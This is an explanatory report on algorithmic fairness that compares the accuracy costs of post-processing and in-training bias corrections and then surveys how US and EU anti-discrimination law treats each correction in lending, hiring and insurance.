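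## What each correction costs in accuracy

Narrowing a group gap usually makes a model's predictions match the labels less often. Researchers disagree about which kind of correction loses less accuracy. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still takes the traditional view that training with a fairness term typically gives the best trade-off. On this view, post-processing is a fallback for organisations that cannot retrain.

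Some of the accuracy loss comes from the fairness criterion, whichever method enforces it. If two groups of $n$ people each have favourable labels at rates $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, any rule that satisfies demographic parity makes at least $n\,|\pi_0-\pi_1|$ mistakes. In the lending example, the officers approved 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, so a rule that satisfies parity makes at least 500 mistakes out of 2,000, even if it has access to every label. Equal opportunity and equalized odds have no such minimum, because a perfect model satisfies both.

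### Starting from the best possible score

The main argument against that view is the proof by Hardt and colleagues described earlier, in which swapping the inputs of people with the same score and group changes neither the errors nor the gap. The proof applies to a perfect score, meaning the expected label given all the inputs and the protected attribute, $R=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,A]$. No model, however it is trained, can beat the best predictor derived from such a score.

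The invented lender's score is not perfect in this sense because its model does not use A. The table compares three ways for the lender to satisfy equalized odds, each of which disagrees with the officers' labels as rarely as possible.

| Rule | Information used | Mistakes out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds on the original score | Group-blind score, group | 757 |
| Best group-blind rule | Income, postcode | 700 |
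| Group thresholds on a score fitted with A | Income, group | 667 |

The best group-blind rule approves all steady earners in the favoured postcode, 75% of those in the disfavoured one, and 25% of people without a steady income in the favoured postcode. The third row shows that correcting the model's output can beat correcting the model, though a developer who compared only the first two rows would conclude the opposite. Group thresholds did worst in the first row only because the lender had deleted A before training.

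Hardt and colleagues also bound the accuracy lost by using an imperfect score. Let $d$ be the largest difference, over all thresholds, groups and labels, between the shares of people above the threshold under the actual and perfect scores. The best equalized-odds adjustment of the actual score then has an error rate at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ above the best possible. If $d$ is 0.02, that is at most 5.7 percentage points.

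### Group thresholds against group-blind rules

Lipton and colleagues prove a related result about approval rates. If a group-blind rule is replaced by a separate score threshold for each group, chosen to keep each group's approval rate the same, the thresholds are more accurate unless they produce the same decisions as the rule. The theorem again assumes that the score uses all the inputs and group membership.

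Let $p$ be a person's chance of having the favourable label. Approving that person is correct with probability $p$ and refusing is correct with probability $1-p$, so approving rather than refusing adds $2p-1$ to the expected number of correct decisions. If the number of approvals in each group is fixed, accuracy is highest when they go to the people in that group with the highest $p$, whom a threshold on $p$ selects. A group-blind rule that credits long hair will sometimes refuse a woman with a high $p$ and hire another woman with a lower one. Hiring the first woman instead of the second would raise accuracy without changing women's hiring rate.

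In the graduate admissions data, the constrained model raised women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds for each group raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point. Lipton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The ratio in the table is the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's, so 100% means parity. The last column shows the ratio that thresholds achieved at the constrained model's accuracy.

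| Prediction (protected attribute) | Ordinary model: accuracy / ratio | Constrained training: accuracy / ratio | Group thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (gender) | 85% / 31% | 85% / 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to marketing (marital status) | 89% / 82% | 89% / 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default (gender) | 82% / 88% | 74% / 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee departure (marital status) | 87% / 65% | 86% / 69% | 100.4% |
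| Customer departure (marital status) | 80% / 49% | 79% / 84% | 100.2% |

Constrained training moved the ratio away from parity on two datasets, and on one of them it also lowered accuracy by eight points. These failures come from the particular training method, which limits a correlation as a stand-in for the approval gap, and do not follow from the theorem. A better method would therefore narrow the difference. Lipton and colleagues argue that the theorem limits every group-blind method, and they say they were not trying to beat this one.

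The theorem compares a rule that knows each person's group with one that doesn't. When both corrections are group-blind, the stage at which the developer intervenes matters much less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the most accurate group-blind rule for decisions with any number of possible outcomes. Under demographic parity, it chooses the outcome $i$ with the highest value of

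$$\Pr(Y=i\mid x)+\sum_a \lambda_{i,a}\left(1-\frac{\Pr(A=a\mid x)}{\Pr(A=a)}\right),$$

where tuning sets the weights $\lambda_{i,a}$. They give one algorithm that learns this rule during training and another that applies it to a finished model, and prove that both approach the same best trade-off as the data grow. When they used both together on two tabular datasets, the results generally fell between those of either alone. Eberhard and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between their offset and the equivalent training method. The second term in the formula is a guess at the person's group, so either version can introduce proxy reliance.

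### When the model has discarded what the correction needs

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how badly post-processing can perform when the model's output contains too little information. In their example, half of all people have the favourable label. Group membership A matches the label 95% of the time, and a legitimate record X matches it 90% of the time. X and A are independent given the label.

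The most accurate yes/no classifier copies A and has an error rate of 5%. It approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so the true and false positive rates are both 100% in group 1 and both 0% in group 0. An adjustment that receives only this decision and the group cannot tell members of the same group apart. To satisfy equalized odds, it must give everyone the same chance of approval, which raises the error rate to 50%. A classifier that copies X instead satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 10%, because its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10% in both groups.

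The problem disappears if the vendor supplies the full score. By Bayes' rule, being in group 1 multiplies the odds of a favourable label by 19, and being in the other group divides them by 19. A good record multiplies the odds by 9, and a bad one divides them by 9.

| Group (A) | Record (X) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.321 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

A single threshold of 0.5 makes the predictions equal A. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 make them equal X instead, with a 10% error rate, the lowest possible under equalized odds. According to Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, this is why the counterexample doesn't contradict their proof that post-processing is near-optimal, since their method starts from a score.

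A score is not always enough, however. Woodworth and colleagues also consider models limited to a few inputs, as a lender might require for a scorecard that staff fill in by hand. If only one input is allowed, training to minimise squared error selects A. Every member of a group then has the same score, 0.95 in one group and 0.05 in the other, so the adjustment again cannot distinguish between members of the same group. After adjustment, the mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a model that uses X. Training to minimise hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines, causes the same problem even without a limit on inputs, because the best predictor under that loss is effectively a yes/no answer.

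Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers must in general consider fairness during training. Their procedure does this and then adjusts the result on fresh data, combining both kinds of correction. They also prove that finding the best yes/no classifier under equalized odds is computationally intractable in general, and they propose a weaker criterion that developers can enforce efficiently for linear models.

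### The benchmark of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such cases occur in practice by training 11,000 models across 11 evaluation scenarios. They used six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records each. Five came from the American census and covered income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house, and the sixth covered medical spending. For each scenario, they trained 20 types of model 50 times each with different settings. Some were ordinary models, and others used one of five fairness methods that change the data or the training.

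Cruz and Hardt designed their study to avoid two errors in earlier comparisons. The first is to compare methods that leave different gaps between groups. Researchers usually made post-processing eliminate the gap but let the training methods leave some of it, which reduces accuracy less. Cruz and Hardt let post-processing leave the same gap as the training method. The second error is to start from models of different quality. If a new training method uses a better neural network than the baseline, its higher accuracy may come from the network rather than from the way it reduces the gap.

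They address the second error by "unprocessing", which means taking the scores of a model trained for fairness and choosing the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring the gap. This recovers the unconstrained model implicit in the fair one, so they can compare all 1,000 models in a scenario on accuracy alone. They then pick the most accurate model, adjust its group thresholds to meet each possible limit on the gap, and test the results on new data.

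In every scenario, the adjusted versions of that single model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap between groups, within the margin of error. Woodworth's cases did not arise. Cruz and Hardt suggest this is because methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, produce nearly perfect scores on tabular data. Post-processing also needed far less computation. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary boosted model.

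Fairness methods applied before or during training can still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy had been trained with such a method. Two of these models used a method that removes correlations between the inputs and race before training, and the third used grid search. These models produced more accurate scores, and applying group thresholds to those scores gave the best trade-offs.

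The benchmark uses tabular data and measures gaps in error rates. It does not test reliance on proxies, so a model on the best trade-off curve could still depend heavily on postcode. An organisation that cannot use group membership when making decisions cannot apply the best-performing method.

Some later results still favour debiasing during training over post-processing. On the Adult data, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 83.3% accuracy for its training penalty and 80.3% for post-processing, with equalized-odds gaps of 2.3 and 2.1 points respectively. The gaps are too similar to explain the difference in accuracy, but differences between the underlying models might. A better test would unprocess the penalized model and set group thresholds on its scores.

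The loss in accuracy also depends on the post-processing method. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic applied three corrections for demographic parity to the same kinds of model on Adult. With random forests, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.4% under their own threshold rule, 83.9% under exponentiated gradient, and 81.0% under an adaptation of the Hardt method. With logistic regression, exponentiated gradient was slightly more accurate than their rule (83.3% against 83.0%). Differences that small may not hold in a new sample. Narla cites an earlier comparison that found the results of fairness methods depend on how researchers split the data into training and test sets.

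### Images, text, synthetic data and changing populations

There is less evidence outside tabular data. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used seven image datasets to compare debiasing methods with an ordinary model tuned just as carefully. Most of the methods did not reliably beat it. Penalties on gaps between groups narrowed those gaps but reduced accuracy. When the task was to recognise wavy hair in CelebA photographs, one penalty raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9, where 100 means no gap, and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%. Another nearly eliminated the difference in positive predictions between men and women but lowered accuracy to 80.3%.

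OxonFair, the only post-processing method tested, narrowed the equalized-odds gap on three datasets and widened it on three others. On a set of skin-lesion images, it raised the equalized-odds score from 86.8 to 99.3 while the AUC stayed at about 88. But AUC does not depend on the decision thresholds, so it cannot measure how many more mistakes the adjusted decisions contained. Tan and colleagues also selected models mainly for equal accuracy across groups, so their results do not test Cruz and Hardt's finding on images.

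Training on randomly distorted copies of the photographs did best, although it is not a fairness method. It raised accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets but did not narrow every gap between groups. Similarly, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic found in 768 experiments on image networks that larger networks with more prior training had lower error rates after correction. Enforcing demographic parity between men and women when predicting who was "attractive" still lowered their networks' accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points.

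For text, the general exam that Karvonen and Marks used to check their internal edit does not measure the accuracy of hiring decisions.

Post-processing has a clearer advantage when the training data are noisy. Some organisations train on synthetic records, which imitate real ones with enough noise added to protect individuals' privacy. *Where to Intervene?* found post-processing the most reliable option in this setting, because it adjusts predictions without learning a fair model from the noisy records. Equalized-odds adjustment and a rule that changes only decisions near the threshold were both stable, but a version of equalized-odds adjustment that also tries to keep scores calibrated was erratic.

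When the population changes, a correction can stay fair and become less accurate. Under the kind of change that Asiaee and Aryan study, where only a group's share of favourable labels, $\pi_a$, affects its results, the group's error rate is

$$\pi_a(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a)+(1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a,$$

so an organisation can estimate the new cost from unlabelled applications once it has estimated $\pi_a$. After the lender's parity adjustment, group 1's error rate is 36.6%. If the group's share of favourable labels rose from a quarter to a half, it would be 38.8%. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, resetting the thresholds restored parity with little loss of accuracy.

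### Accuracy against biased labels

All of these comparisons count a disagreement with the label as a mistake. If the labels are accurate, a correction that lowers accuracy leads to more predictions that are actually wrong, even when it removes a proxy. In the profiling scenario of Hardt and colleagues, the score that uses group membership predicts repayment correctly for 92% of applicants, compared with 84% for the financial record alone. A lender that stops profiling in that scenario will make more bad loans or refuse more people who would have repaid.

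If the labels record prejudice, the same calculation can give a model a higher score for reproducing it. The next table shows how several rules from the lending example score against the officers' decisions, and then against even-handed labels, which apply the officers' standard for group 0 to everyone.

| Rule | Accuracy, officers' labels | Accuracy, even-handed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all of group 0 and none of group 1 | 75% | 50% |
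| Original model, if 95% of each group lived in its typical postcode | 69% | 45% |
| Original model, with the actual 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Proxy-free rule (approve steady earners) | 65% | 65% |

Deciding by group alone is the most accurate rule when measured against the officers' labels. A group-blind model can approach that accuracy only through a proxy, and a better proxy brings it closer. With postcodes as they are, the original model and the proxy-free rule are both 65% accurate, so removing the postcode doesn't lower accuracy. If postcodes indicated the group more precisely, removing them would appear to lower accuracy by four percentage points. Measured against the even-handed labels, removing them raises accuracy by 20 points in both cases.

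Equalized odds does not correct for this. The best possible rule under that criterion, which makes 667 mistakes in the first table, refuses a sixth of group 1's steady earners and approves a sixth of the people in group 0 who have no steady income. It ranks best because a mistake here means a disagreement with the officers' labels.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic tested a case in which only the training data were biased. Using real records of credit card customers, they dropped half of the training examples in which sex and default did not match in a chosen way, and left the test data unchanged. Correcting the models for demographic parity then raised test accuracy for all four types of model, by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. If the test data had had the same bias as the training data, the correction could have appeared to lower accuracy. A lender that doubts its labels therefore needs a sample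 of cases with more trustworthy ones, such as applications that several officers reassess without seeing the name or address, before it rejects a correction for reducing accuracy.

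## What anti-discrimination law allows

Group thresholds have better accuracy figures, but an American employer or lender usually cannot lawfully use them, because they give people with the same score different decisions based on race or sex. Corrections that do not use the protected attribute, A, at decision time are easier to defend, though some researchers doubt that this is enough.

### Treatment and impact

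American law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group much more than others without a good enough reason.

The invented lender's model never received A, so a disparate treatment claim would need evidence that someone meant the postcode to stand in for race. A disparate impact claim could start from the approval rates of 40% and 10%. The lender would then have to show that its model served a legitimate business need, and it could still lose if another model would serve that need with a smaller gap in approval rates.

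Not every statute allows claims of the second kind. The Supreme Court has accepted them under the laws on employment, age discrimination at work and housing, which includes mortgages. It has never decided whether they are available under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law on discrimination in lending, according to the review of cases in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending.)

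European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than another person in a comparable situation, and the law allows it only under specific exceptions. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify it by showing that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

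Using a proxy can be direct or indirect discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up, out of customers' reach, in a mainly Roma district. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin. It also held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could complain. A lender that penalised a postcode because of who lived there would be in a similar position, and steady earners from group 0 in that postcode might have a claim too. If a model merely learned the penalty from old records, indirect discrimination seems the better fit.

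Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a model can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic, and most discrimination statutes do not cover those classes even if the result is unfair.

### When each correction uses group membership

| Correction | Uses A to train or tune | Uses the applicant's own A to decide | Main legal question in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
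| Group thresholds | Yes | Yes | Whether any exception permits open disparate treatment |
| Gap penalty | Yes | No | Whether rewarding inputs that indicate the group is disparate treatment |
| Averaging A out | Yes | No | Whether fitting a model with A counts as using A |
| Erasing group information | Yes | No | Whether the edited model favours a group through what remains |
| Deleting a proxy | No | No | Whether the new model still has an unjustified disparate impact |

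These differences do not match the division between post-processing and in-model debiasing. The correction in *FRAPPÉ* is applied after training but needs A only for past cases, so it belongs with the gap penalties. A model that takes A as an ordinary input uses it for every applicant, even though no post-processing is involved.

### Title VII's rule on cut-off scores

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. A 1991 amendment bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress passed it to end "race-norming", in which the US Employment Service had reported aptitude scores as percentiles within each applicant's racial group.

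In hiring, the amendment prohibits nearly every use a derived predictor can make of A, including group thresholds, shifted scores and lotteries with different odds for each group. As Lohaus and colleagues note, it applies even if the employer's purpose is affirmative action. The amendment does not cover age or disability, and its wording leaves open whether a model that ranks résumés is an "employment-related test". An employer that successfully argued that it is not would still face Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment.

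Lenders face a similar obstacle. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a credit scoring system to use only one protected characteristic, age, and only if it does not count against elderly applicants. The Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, which would also cover thresholds set outside the scoring system, since the threshold decides who gets the loan.

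### The dispute over gap penalties

Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), argue that the safest course for an organisation is to build non-discrimination into a model's initial design. They draw on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training with a gap penalty resembles designing the test in this way, while moving the thresholds after the model has produced its scores is closer to discarding the results.

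Lohaus and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from their finding that penalised image networks behaved much like networks that shift scores by apparent gender. Their legal argument has three steps:

1. Treating people differently by inferred race or sex can be disparate treatment, just as it can when the information comes from a form.
2. A network built to shift scores by inferred gender therefore commits disparate treatment openly.
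3. Courts infer disparate treatment from systematic behaviour when they have no direct evidence of motive. A penalised network that makes the same decisions should get the same legal answer.

They think such methods are probably unlawful in many American settings, and they want legislation that explicitly permits using them to reduce disparate impact.

The legal scholar Jason Bent goes further in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2019). One of his arguments is that using racial data together with a fairness constraint already shows an intention to treat races differently, even if the finished model never receives race. That seems too broad, because a penalty on differences in error rates may only make a model about equally accurate for everyone. Bent also suggests treating each decision that the constraint changes as evidence of different treatment, but simply retraining a neural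 network changes some decisions too. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that disparate treatment depends on intent, and that even using A at decision time can therefore sometimes be lawful.

Kroll and colleagues see safety in early design, but much of it comes from nobody knowing how the finished model closes the gap. A careful developer should test for proxy reliance, and doing so gives up that protection. The credit union would learn from its own tests that its penalised model rewards the disfavoured postcode.

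The invented lender has a better defence. Disparate treatment means treating similarly situated people differently, and two applicants with the same score are not similarly situated if prejudice lowered one of the scores. Steady earners in the disfavoured postcode scored 0.5 because of the officers' bias, so raising their scores corrects an error. The credit union cannot make this argument, because its past decisions were even-handed. No American court appears to have ruled on whether training with a gap penalty is disparate treatment.

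### Averaging and erasure

Averaging is easier to defend against a claim of disparate treatment, because changing the applicant's group cannot change the result. But it may conflict with Regulation B's rule on variables. A model fitted with race has used race as a variable at one stage, and the commentary does not cover a variable that the lender averages out before deciding. A cautious lender would want the regulator's view before using this method.

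European insurers have somewhat clearer guidance. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ended sex-based insurance premiums for new contracts from December 21, 2012. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still let insurers collect and use information on sex for purposes such as internal pricing, as long as individual premiums do not differ by sex. They also allow rating factors that correlate with sex if those factors are true risk factors in their own right, a principle that averaging expresses as a formula. For example, insurers may use engine size even if men drive more powerful cars.

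Developers erase group information to stop group membership from influencing the decision, which is close to the purpose of the ban on disparate treatment. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their findings to hold for networks trained to remove that information. But for the credit union, erasure produced exactly the same scores as a strong gap penalty, so a court that judged models by their behaviour would have to treat the two alike.

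The internal edit that Karvonen and Marks tested on hiring models applies one formula to every résumé, but the size of the change depends on the race and gender that the model has inferred. An opponent could therefore describe the edit as adjusting scores by race. The employer's best evidence against that claim would be paired applications showing that a candidate gets the same decision under a different name.

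### Federal policy since April 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability as far as the government can. It directed agencies to give enforcement of such rules a low priority. The order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Workers can therefore still sue, but they can expect little federal help. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close the remaining complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

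Credit rules have changed more. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its results. The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and told Congress so that spring.

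The new commentary still forbids lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies in order to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that deliberately penalised a postcode to keep out one race would violate this rule. Because the rule also covers advantages, a lender might violate it by training its model to reward the postcode in order to approve more people of that race. Removing a proxy's influence is less risky under this rule than using the proxy to offset a gap between groups.

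The rule also narrows an exception that lets lenders openly consider group membership. A "special purpose credit programme" may reserve loans for people who would not otherwise get them, but for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The prohibition does not cover certain programmes run by nonprofit organisations, which the Act exempts separately.

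Some lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm in the rule that they could keep estimating applicants' groups to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule therefore neither forbids the statistical tests needed for a correction nor protects lenders that run them.

The legal dispute is about what Congress meant in the 1970s. The bureau relies on the Act's wording, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but has no phrase about effects like the housing law's "otherwise make unavailable". Opponents note that committee reports on the 1976 version of the Act endorsed looking at the effects of a creditor's practices. The Ninth Circuit accepted disparate-impact claims in 1982, and the Fifth Circuit did so in 1987 in a judgment later vacated on other grounds. Two other appeals courts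 have assumed without deciding that such claims exist.

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and the parties are scheduled to file arguments until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Lenders must follow the amended rule in December 2026, but a court could still set it aside.

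### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Under the old effects test, a practice with a disparate impact was lawful only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. Lenders therefore began to look for a "less discriminatory alternative". They train many versions of a model with different inputs, settings or penalties, estimate each applicant's group, and compare the versions' predictive performance and each group's approval rates. If a version performs about as well and has a smaller gap in approval rates, the lender should adopt it or have a good reason not to.

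The search can include any correction that produces one model applied in the same way to everyone, such as deleting or adjusting an input, reweighting the training data, or adding a penalty for gaps between groups. It cannot include separate thresholds for each group, because the lender would be using disparate treatment to fix disparate impact. Averaging can be included in principle, subject to the question about variables.

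But a search that compares only accuracy and approval rates can select the wrong kind of correction, as the two invented organisations illustrate:

| Model | Approval rates, group 0 / group 1 | Expected agreement with labels | People whose decision depends on postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, original | 40% / 10% | 65% | Those with a steady income |
| Lender, postcode deleted | 50% / 50% | 65% | Nobody |
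| Credit union, original | 80% / 20% | 65% | Nobody |
| Credit union, strong gap penalty | 84% / 84% | 65% | Those without a steady income |

In both cases the alternative closes the gap without reducing measured accuracy, so the search would select it, even though it creates proxy reliance at the credit union. The credit union might first notice that the penalised model makes 680 extra loans, half of them to applicants with the unfavourable label. Adding a limit on proxy reliance to the search would exclude the penalised model directly.

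The law has never specified how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce group disparities. When Relman Colfax, an outside law firm, finished reviewing Upstart, the lending company that employs Sharma, in 2024, the firm and the company still disagreed about whether an alternative model performed well enough to adopt.

The CFPB's new rule removes the effects test that made these searches necessary under Regulation B, but other laws still give reason to run them. Housing law covers mortgages, Title VII has a similar test for employers, and some states enforce their own rules. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included its use of the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The state said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the model.

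### Insurance and AI laws in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models that unfairly discriminate. Discrimination is unfair under the law when the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, its use has a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and that outcome exceeds what the link to insurance losses and costs can reasonably justify. State regulations require life insurers, and since October 2025 also car and health insurers, to have systems for managing this risk. A 2023 draft testing rule, which is not binding, would have required life insurers to estimate race from names and addresses and investigate approval gaps of five percentage points or more.

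In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 11, 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services expects an insurer to first check whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should establish whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, then search for a less discriminatory variable or method and document the result. The insurer can keep a gap that it can justify, but only after this search. The department suggests several statistical measures for the check but sets no single passing threshold.

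The 2024 version of Colorado's broader AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The AI company xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The government's complaint, quoted in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describes the law as distorting model outputs in a way that forces companies to discriminate. If a court accepted that reasoning, gap penalties adopted to satisfy such a law would be the obvious target for legal challenges. The state agreed not to enforce the law, and the judge suspended the case's deadlines without ruling on the claim.

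On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, so the 2024 law never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence decisions such as loans. It is due to apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although xAI's case could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

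### Sensitive data and positive action in the European Union

European developers often face a data-protection problem before a discrimination-law one. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so developers can usually train with them more easily.

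Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Providers may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

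The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules and extending the exception to more systems and to the organisations that use them. The exception's start date and scope depend on the final form of that proposal, so a developer should check the amended text before relying on the exception.

These conditions suit corrections that need A only for training, such as averaging, erasure or a gap penalty. They suit group thresholds poorly, because a lender would need each new applicant's ethnic origin and could not delete the data when the developer finished its work. Permission to process the data does not make unequal treatment lawful.

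EU law is more permissive than American law towards remedies that favour a disadvantaged group, as Lohaus and colleagues note, but it still limits them. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice allowed a public employer to prefer women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented, provided each man's application received an individual assessment that could override the preference. A lower threshold applied automatically to every woman would not meet that condition.
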